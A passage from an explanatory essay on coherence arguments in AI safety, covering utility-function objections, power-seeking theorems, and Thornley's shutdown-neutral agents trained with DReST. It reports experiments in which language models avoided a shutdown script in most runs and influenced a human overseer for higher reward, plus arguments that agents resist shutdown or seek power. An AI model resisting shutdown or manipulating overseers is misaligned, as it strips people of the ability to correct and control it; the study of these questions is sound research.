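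Miller and colleagues think the result depends on how much competition an AI faces. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it has no need to change its utility function. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, such as adding a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. If many equally powerful AIs are struggling to survive, they may all end up with nearly the same utility function, one that suits bargaining and survival and keeps little of their original goals. This last prediction holds only if competition is so fierce that even a small disadvantage is fatal.

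The AI in the example maximises a utility function both before and after the change, but no function of paperclips alone describes all its choices, because at first it would have chosen ten paperclips over eight and later it chooses eight over ten. Strategic pressure can therefore make an agent's choices less consistent over time, even if each version of the agent obeys the axioms.

### Searching for the unknown

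The LessWrong essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that the ability to make discoveries is incompatible with coherent preferences. A superintelligence should be able to keep producing new things, so it must pursue goals whose results it can't specify in advance. In the essay's example, a scientist searches for alien life, which might lead to an invasion, a peaceful first contact or just a Nobel Prize, and the scientist has no basis for considering one more likely than another. The search therefore has no single place in the scientist's preference ranking. But the scientist wants to do the search for its own sake and doesn't seem to be following a dominated strategy.

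The essay supports this with a model in which an agent turns signals into variables, works out how the variables are related, and then ranks its plans. The variables' meanings may change between steps, so the agent can't be sure what it is ranking. Commenters struggled to work out what inputs the model's functions take, and the author's replies didn't fully resolve this.

The example doesn't show that the scientist's preferences are incoherent. An action that may lead to very good or very bad results is a lottery, which expected utility theory is designed to handle. If the scientist values the search itself, a utility function can include that too. The essay addresses this objection in a footnote, but says only that the scientist's choices might differ enough from those that a coherent utility function would recommend.

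The essay is more convincing about probabilities. If the scientist can't assign any, the search may be like a bet on Ellsberg's urn, or there may be a preferential gap between searching and staying at home. Savage's theory also requires a list of all possible states and outcomes, but a scientist will sometimes discover something that wasn't on the list and must then extend their preferences to cover it. They might do this consistently, but the axioms don't determine how.

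## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

If utility functions can reward the scientist's search for its own sake, they can reward anything else an agent does. In that case, we may learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an inference from the coherence argument to the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this inference fails because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function.

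### A function for every program

Let a history be a complete record of what an agent has observed and done. For any program, we can define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the program would have taken at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The program always gets a utility of 1, and nothing can get more. It therefore maximises expected utility, whatever it does.

The utility function has to score whole histories, not single actions. Suppose a robot's program makes it take two steps and then walk off a ledge. If the robot got a point for each action that matched the program, it would earn three points before it was destroyed. If it stopped at the ledge instead, it would miss the third point but could earn more later, so following the program might not earn it the most points.

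One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. A reader wondered whether it might still be dangerous, since it could seize resources so that it could keep twitching. A robot that planned how to twitch as much as possible might do that, but one that just feeds random numbers to its motors doesn't plan anything. If it breaks down, we can say it was maximising a utility function that assigns a utility of 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. That description fits the robot's behaviour but gives us no reason to expect it to protect itself.

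Shah also questions whether the axioms support an argument that AI is dangerous. In a perfectly predictable world there would be no lotteries, so independence and continuity would not apply, and the agent would only need a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. A superintelligent AI with bad goals would presumably be just as dangerous there as in our world. The danger must then come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, which the axioms don't specify. Shah doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because he thinks developers may well build goal-directed systems. But that is a prediction about developers, and no theorem about preferences implies it.

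### Dating the soup

The same freedom can make a violation of the axioms disappear. Take the agent that paid a penny to swap soup for pasta, another to swap pasta for curry and a third to get soup again. Suppose the swaps happened at one, two and three o'clock, and that the agent's utility for having each dish depends on the time:

| | Soup | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One o'clock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
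| Two o'clock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three o'clock | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a penny is worth 0.01 units of utility, the agent gets 2.97 from making all three swaps and 1 from keeping the soup throughout. On this description, its preferences are transitive and nobody has exploited it, since it paid three pennies to get variety, which it likes.

The money pump works only if soup at three o'clock counts as the same outcome as the soup the agent started with. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that transitivity becomes an empty requirement if we may split outcomes as finely as we like.

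Gustafsson's answer was to count only the differences that it is rational to care about, but consistency alone doesn't determine which those are. Broome used the problem against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the view by arguing that standard decision theory already assumes that a decision problem's description includes everything relevant. On this defence, a theorist has to settle what the outcomes are before checking whether anyone's preferences over them are transitive.

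We could also ask the agent whether the time matters to it, but that would mean admitting that its choices alone can't settle the question, and an AI's answer might not be reliable. An engineer can do somewhat better by running three copies of a program from the same saved state and offering each copy a different pair of dishes. If their choices form a cycle, the time of day can't explain it. Someone could still count curry chosen over pasta as a different outcome from curry chosen over soup, but the agent would then be as hard to predict as one that counts forgone risks.

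### Ways to make the model informative

A useful utility function is shorter than the behaviour it describes. If an agent's preferences over ten outcomes are complete and transitive, ten numbers are enough to record its choice from each of the 45 pairs. Shah's function is no shorter than the behaviour, because we have to know the agent's program already to say which sequence of actions gets a utility of 1. An agent that chooses among ten actions twenty times can produce 10²⁰ different sequences.

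We could therefore consider only simple functions. This excludes functions that amount to enormous tables, but not the twitching robot's, which is very simple. It also helps to compare the function with the behaviour it describes. "Win the game" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves and helps us predict the program's moves in new positions, whereas "twitch" only repeats what we have already seen the robot do.

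Another approach is to assume that the agent wants some resource only for its uses, much as economists assume that people prefer more of a good to less. If the agent wants pennies only for what they can buy, and cares only about which dish it ends up with, it has wasted three pennies. This argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no use for pennies.

Defenders of the coherence argument often restrict utility to future outcomes. They can expect trained systems to fit this restriction if developers grade them by their results, but that expectation rests on the training method, not on the axioms. Developers can also grade what a system does along the way, such as whether it asks permission before spending money. The system might then come to care about its own actions as well as their results.

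### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result about an agent for which only the state at a final time T has value in itself. The agent sees the current state and acts at each time step until T. The current state and the agent's action together determine the next state.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the garden, and every hour it can stay where it is or move to either of the other two. Its program always makes it stay. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there even though it could have ended in the garden, so for the program to be optimal, ending in the kitchen must be worth at least as much as ending in the garden. If it starts in the garden, the same reasoning shows the reverse. The argument also applies to the hall, so the program is optimal only if all three places are equally good to end up in.

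The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, T) be the value of ending in state S. At earlier times,

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A program is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that at some time step it would move to A from one state and to B from another, although it could move to either from both. If the program is optimal, A and B must have the same value at that time. The value of A is the value of the final state that the program goes on to reach from A, and likewise for B, so those two final states must be equally valuable. If they are the same state, this condition is met automatically, and the inconsistent choices between A and B do not rule out optimality.

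If X ties with Y and Y with Z, then X ties with Z, and a cycle of choices also forces a tie. If the ties connect all the final states, the program is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise the final states fall into at least two groups, and we can number the groups so that the program never ends in one group when it could have reached a higher-numbered one. For example, if the robot goes from the hall to the garden but otherwise stays put, the kitchen and the garden tie, and its program is optimal if both are worth 1 and the hall is worth 0.

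This theorem doesn't involve a trader, so it doesn't matter whether traders who exploit cycles are rare. The agent also doesn't have to be perfect. If the robot that always stays put comes within 0.1 of the best achievable value from every room, no two rooms can differ in value by more than 0.1.

The result depends on earlier states having no value. If the robot can also receive value each hour, a large hourly bonus for staying put makes its program optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence arguments apply to agents that care mainly about distant results. If no utility function over final results fits an agent's behaviour, short-range objectives must dominate that behaviour, to the extent that the agent is maximising anything.

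Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. It doesn't derive any probabilities, and the proof fails if the agent can't see what state it is in. The theorem also assumes that final states have numerical values, which makes preferences between them complete. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms could stay put without ever passing up a room it preferred. No useful set of numbers would fit its program, but Thornley would expect that of an agent with gaps. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence concerns the preferences an agent reveals by its choices, whatever other preferences it may have. The robot is incoherent by their definition, but that doesn't give it a reason to change.

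A reader commenting on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepts that an agent from this restricted class might be frightening, but asks why we should expect a superintelligence to belong to it. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, and the best available reason is probably that training on results would tend to produce such agents.

### What an agent with unknown goals would want

If an AI does care about future outcomes, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which outcomes it wants. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help achieve so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. *Instrumental Convergence?* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as urging humility about what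 a superintelligence would ultimately want, but not about the means it would use.

Omohundro and Bostrom also put an agent's preservation of its own goals on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep the goals it has.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that power would make an agent's goals more likely to be achieved, and that the agent would pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show that AI threatens humanity's survival, one would have to show that many agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

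### Counting reward functions

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the thesis precise. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, collects a reward that depends on which state it is in, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent in s could expect to do if we didn't know what it wanted.

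"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. It also proves that, under certain conditions, moving to the state with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and reshuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many reshufflings favour the state with more options as favour the other.

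For example, suppose an agent must choose one of four states and stay in it for ever. One of them is being switched off, and the states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent avoids it in the other 18.

This argument assumes that rewards depend on states and that every reshuffling counts equally. To see why the first assumption matters, consider an agent that chooses between two buttons three times. The left button makes it rich, but its utility depends only on the sequence of presses. Four of the eight possible sequences start with left and four with right, so an agent with randomly assigned utilities is equally likely to start with either. If utility can depend on actions in this way, as in Shah's construction, the agent has no tendency to seek wealth.

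### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Turner and colleagues use their theorem to argue that agents will avoid being switched off. Thorstad argues that this would explain why we couldn't simply stop an AI that we already knew was trying to disempower people, but it doesn't show that an AI would try, which is the premise in dispute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad notes that an agent might want power in their sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

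He also thinks the problem would be easy to fix if the theorem were a good guide to behaviour. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of every future available elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there. In the example with four states, replacing "off" with ten kinds of sheep-counting makes 13 states, and the best of them is in Dreamland in ten out of every 13 reshufflings.

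A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all ten "off" states are much the same and value them about equally. We then can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, whether we count one "off" state or ten. This is Broome's problem again, because the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent's behaviour under reshuffled values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings under which he would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably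 good training.

This seems right as a criticism of the counting argument, but Thorstad has only weak evidence on the separate question of whether training is good enough. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer about an imaginary case doesn't show how it would act when it could gain power.

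### Tarsney on power by default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees with a finite set of outcomes and does not assume that the agent adds up rewards over time. The agent maximises expected utility, which depends only on the final outcome. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability, and the agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others.

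Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. In Tarsney's framework, a position promotes an agent's goals to the extent that it raises the expected utility the agent can achieve. An agent has more power in this framework when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

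In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more. Suppose one key opens rooms A and B and another opens only A. An agent that prefers B takes the first key, and for one that prefers A, either key will do. If the agent is equally likely to prefer either room, is never indifferent between them, and tosses a coin when either key will do, it takes the first key three times out of four. Staying in operation is roughly like holding the first key, because an agent that can get the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing loses no options by surviving.

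More power is sometimes better whatever the agent's goals are. Suppose three outcomes each have a probability of 1/3, and with more energy the agent could raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4 each. Unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, it will want the energy and will give up something or take some risk to get it.

Thorstad's last objection doesn't affect these two results, because neither depends on treating all reshufflings alike. Both do assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes and that it gains the extra options without losing others. Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney acknowledges that they will rarely fit either pattern.

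To compare more positions, he allows outcomes to be relabelled, which does require assuming that no outcome is favoured. Even then, a position with more options isn't always more likely to be chosen. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up, plus another lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. It is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position if that position's options extend beyond the relabelled copy in every direction.

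Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose an agent can either rule out one of three outcomes and get each of the others with probability 1/2, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 4/5 from raising the probability of a good one. An agent that cares about a single outcome gets 1/2 from ruling out one of the others and 3/5 from raising the probability of its favourite. We can't say which position a random agent will probably choose without knowing how common each type is.

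The prediction is stronger if an AI can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser in this framework would prefer any other position, and most would strictly prefer absolute power to most alternatives. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If an AI has many rivals, the thesis may predict little about what it will do when seeking power is risky and rules out some things it might want, such as a quiet life.

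An AI might also object to seizing power as such. Tarsney thinks that because of this possibility, we couldn't be certain that an agent would seek power in any given situation. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, he suggests, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so it might still be more likely than not to seek power. But developers who train an AI to respect people's control are trying to make the aversion more likely. Such an AI might count "I took power and then gave it back" as a different outcome from "I never took power". If outcomes are described that finely, even the most powerful agent lacks absolute power, because once it has taken control, it can't bring about a history in which it never did.

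## Building agents that break the completeness axiom on purpose

Developers who train an AI to dislike seizing power are changing what it wants. They could also change the structure of its preferences, treating the axioms as design choices. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls this "constructive decision theory", a third branch alongside descriptive and normative decision theory. It concerns how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way.

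His test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to cause or prevent a button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

### Three theorems about an off switch

Suppose the agent expects that someone will press its button with probability 50% if it does nothing. It could interfere to lower this to 10%, or interfere to raise it to 90%. Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers to be off will try to cause it, if six conditions hold:

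1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what would follow each action.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
4. Moving probability between two results that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

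The agent treats each action as a gamble between the button being pressed and not being pressed (the second condition), and it wants the largest possible chance of whichever outcome it prefers (the sixth).

The agent would have no reason to interfere with the button if it had no preference about it. The second theorem implies that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose such an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long history, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short history and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short history to two in a long one. Each long history can therefore tie with at most one short history, so there are at most six ties, and the agent has a preference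 in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The third theorem shows that an agent willing to wait for a reward will sometimes give up some reward to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather discover five facts today and eight tomorrow than six today and five tomorrow. If it also prefers six today and five tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown, transitivity implies that it would give up one of today's facts to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, a similar argument shows that it would give up a fact to bring it about.

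An agent that leaves its button alone must therefore break at least one of the theorems' conditions, and designers can choose which. They could build an agent that doesn't look ahead, but it would be useless. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function so that the agent is always exactly indifferent about the button. This breaks the first condition, but the agent would have no incentive to keep the button working. Thornley instead gives up completeness.

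### Whether the problem needs this solution

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful. The third condition requires the agent to be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, but an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be. Thorstad argues that the theorems lead to catastrophe only if we assume the agent cares very little about harm or people's wishes, even after an emphatic warning.

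Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

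These results support Thorstad's view that clear requests usually work, at least when a model has little to lose by stopping. Thornley could agree. He thinks it's worthwhile to train an AI to want what people want, or to dislike resisting shutdown, and offers incomplete preferences as a third line of defence in case both fail.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that have many preferences between histories of the same length and none between histories of different lengths. A history's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. Suppose such an agent has been badly trained and wants only paperclips. It always chooses a short history with five paperclips over a short one with four. It chooses at random between a short history with five and a long one with four, and it still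 does so if the long one contains a million. This lack of preference is harder to change than the one between the egg and the album, where a few dollars could be enough to create a preference.

Here "prefers" describes a pattern of choice. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always pick X, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes pick X and sometimes Y. The risk of money pumps need not give the agent a reason to complete its preferences if it can make a plan and keep to it.

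Thornley argues that an agent can pick lengths at random without also resisting shutdown at random. Outside a simple test environment, no action settles exactly when the agent will shut down. A competent agent therefore gives every length some probability whatever it does, so it is choosing between lotteries. He adds the condition, which he expects competent agents to meet, that an agent with no preference between several results won't give up anything to make one of them likelier. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind which ice cream a spinning wheel selects won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

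With some further conditions, this implies what Thornley calls neutrality, which means that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. In one of his examples, the agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend a paperclip resisting it:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short history | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a long history | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if the history is short | 1 | 0 |
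| Paperclips if the history is long | 3 | 2 |

Resisting shutdown produces 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it produces 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately at each length. Allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip at each length, so the neutral agent allows it.

This resembles the well-known mistake of refusing to pay a shady stranger $10 to protect your parked car, on the grounds that you will wish you had kept the money whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one. You should probably pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails in your case because you would rather lose $10 than a windscreen. The neutral agent doesn't prefer the long history to the short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

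A neutral agent might still resist shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Putting several buttons in different places would make this unlikely to matter. The agent might also reason that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and so expect more paperclips in that case. Thornley thinks it would then put as little effort as possible into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. The problem is harder if the agent builds other agents to help it, since they might not be neutral. Thornley expects it to copy itself, which is easy and produces neutral copies, but its preferences don't guarantee this.

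### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward called DReST to make it vary. (The name stands for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", a trajectory being a history.) The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to tell the runs apart. On run i, it gets the following reward for collecting a coin of value c:

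r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at the length it chose. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first run. On the second run, the multiplier is about 0.95 for choosing long again and 1.05 for choosing short. If the agent chooses long every time, the multiplier falls to about 0.2 by the 32nd run. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best option is to choose at random. Whichever length it picks, it still does better by collecting as many coins as it can.

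Two scores measure whether the training has worked. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, an 80–20 split about 0.72, and always choosing the same length 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected at length l) / (most that any policy could collect at length l)

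Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward over more than one run gets the highest possible score on both measures. They also trained very simple agents, which stored their behaviour in a table, to score well in a few small grids.

### What the trained agents did

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method works for neural networks in environments they haven't seen. Each environment was a grid of at most five by five squares, where an agent collected coins until its time ran out and could step on a button to get more time. The researchers trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. Agents with an ordinary reward always chose the same length in a given grid, so their neutrality was zero. The DReST agents had a neutrality of 0.75 with PPO and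 0.77 with A2C.

The DReST agents were also more useful on the test grids, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. This surprised the researchers, because the ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. If so, some other source of randomness might have helped as much.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In a separate test, the models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The DReST model influenced the overseer in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for a model trained with the ordinary reward.

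A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short history and a good and a bad long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long histories a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, on new kinds of task, these probabilities fell to 0.487 for Qwen and 0.502 for Llama, and both models almost never chose the bad options.

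The more important test used 500 prompts with the same structure as the paperclip table. In each prompt, one option did not change the chances of shutdown, while the other made a longer history more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at each length. Nobody had trained the models on choices of this kind.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
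| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

So training on choices between guaranteed histories changed how the models chose between lotteries, as Thornley had predicted. But a fully neutral agent would never sacrifice anything to influence its shutdown. If Qwen picked its answers at random according to these probabilities, it would still make such a sacrifice about three times in ten.

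The researchers also tested the models when influencing shutdown improved the score at each length. Qwen tended to influence shutdown in these cases, as a neutral agent should. Llama still tended not to, so its apparent neutrality may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid anything related to shutdown.

Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and they answered one multiple-choice question at a time, with the scores and probabilities stated in the prompt. A capable agent would have to work these out over a long task, and might find ways to influence its shutdown that no prompt had listed. The researchers plan to test DReST on agents that use computers and browse the web. They haven't yet tested Thornley's main reason for preferring this method, which is that neutrality is simpler than human values and so should be easier to train reliably.

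### What neutrality costs

Thorstad thinks the scores hide a serious loss of performance. In his example, a history lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to extend it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and otherwise collects only what it can reach in two steps.

Suppose one coin is worth 2, the other is worth 4, and the agent can reach only the first within two steps. The ordinary agent then collects 6 and the neutral agent averages 4. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available at the length it chose. If the second coin were worth 998, the ordinary agent would collect 1,000 and the neutral agent would average 501. With an even split between two lengths, the neutral agent can miss up to half of what it could have collected, and with more lengths it can miss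 more. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified until someone shows that the danger is real.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But they write that an agent would have to prefer longer histories to score well on that measure, and they are trying to prevent that preference. They leave measuring how well neutral agents pursue goals in the ordinary sense to future work.

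Thornley responds that a deployed agent won't be choosing at random between lengths. With a few more assumptions, he derives a rule for choosing between lotteries that give some probability to the same lengths. The agent has a separate utility function for each length, calculates its expected utility at each length, and adds the results without weighting them by how likely the lengths are. It therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

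For example, suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If utility is measured in dollars for both early and late shutdown, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. This is sensible if early shutdown is unlikely. But the scores don't depend on how likely it is, so the agent would make the same choice if it were 99% likely to shut down before the $3 arrived. Developers can choose how much each case counts when they train the agent, but they would have to guess in advance how long it is likely to run.

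The agent also won't give up anything to keep itself running, even when its user would want it to. This follows from neutrality, so better training wouldn't remove it. The limitation matters more for a probe on another planet, which has to protect itself, than for an agent that answers customers' emails, whose operators can usually keep it running.

### Putting the off switch first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give up completeness, but for a different reason. They study a robot that tries to learn what a person wants from the person's choices, and can act, do nothing or let the person decide. Here the person's preferences are incomplete. If the person can't compare two answers but developers force a choice, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will then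 conclude that the person is irrational, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli et al. therefore want the robot to allow for incomplete preferences and to remain uncertain about what the person wants.

They also give up continuity to deal with shutdown. If obeying a shutdown instruction has utility 10 for the robot and finishing its task has utility 12, the robot will evade the instruction. Raising the 10 to 1,000 only helps until the robot gets a task with utility above 1,000. They propose ranked utilities, in which obeying the instruction always comes first and the task matters only when choosing between options that obey equally well. What counts as obeying depends on what the person has said, so the robot has no general preference for being on or off.

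This robot would sacrifice anything else in order to obey, whereas Thornley's agent only refuses to make sacrifices, even small ones, in order to disobey. But like the agent that ranked survival above chocolate, the robot may rarely find two options exactly tied on its first priority. It may then spend all its effort improving its microphone, to be surer of hearing future instructions, and never get to the task. Designers could avoid this by ranking only clear cases of obeying and evading, but they would then have to define those cases. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the right preferences are hard to learn from data.

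### Whether a neutral agent has a utility function

No expected utility function over histories can describe a neutral agent that wants paperclips. Suppose leaving its button alone almost certainly leads to a short history with 5 paperclips, and otherwise to a long one with 1,001. Resisting almost certainly leads to a long history with 1,000, and otherwise to a short one with 4. The agent leaves the button alone, because that gives it one more paperclip at each length. It does so however close to certain the likely results are, so a utility function would have to give a short history with 5 paperclips at least as much utility as a long one with 1,000. If we swap "short" and "long" throughout, a long history with 5 must likewise have at least as much utility as a short one with 1,000. Since the agent prefers 1,000 paperclips to 5 at either length, a short history with 5 would then have more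 utility than a short one with 1,000, which contradicts that preference.

Yet Thornley says in a footnote that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, because every choice is then between lotteries that give some probability to the same lengths, and his rule ranks all of those. The rule instead breaks the independence axiom. A given chance of an extra paperclip counts for more if it comes at an unlikely length, so mixing two lotteries with a third, which changes how likely the lengths are, can change which one the agent prefers. An observer could still predict the agent's choices from its utility function for each length, by adding up the expected utilities as the agent does. The economists' model would mainly mispredict what the agent does to influence its own shutdown, as Thornley intends.

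The language models' behaviour is harder to interpret. In the April test with Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller coin was worth between 30 and 50 and the larger one up to 55. The model chose the short history in 564 of 1,000 prompts and the long one in the other 436, and it never took the smaller coin when it had time to reach the larger one. If each coin and each length had a fixed value, the short and long histories could not tie in every prompt, so by Savage's test the model had a preferential gap. But DReST rewards an agent for the share of the available coins it collects, and the best short history and the best long one both score 100%. If we describe the outcomes as shares, the model was indifferent between two equally good options, and a utility function fits its choices.

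## Whether language models' choices satisfy the axioms

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Experimenters can ask it the same question thousands of times, change a single detail, and often read the exact probability of each answer. Since 2023, several groups have used this access to test directly whether models' choices satisfy the axioms.

### Splitting a budget

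The best-known early test, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), used a method from economics. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, 25 times in each of four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its choices with the CCEI, where a score of 1 normally means that some utility function fits all the choices. According to Andrews, the average score was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

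A very simple rule can earn such a score. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would score exactly 1, because that rule maximizes r × b. Andrews suggests that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Wen, where telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

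### Five hundred outcomes

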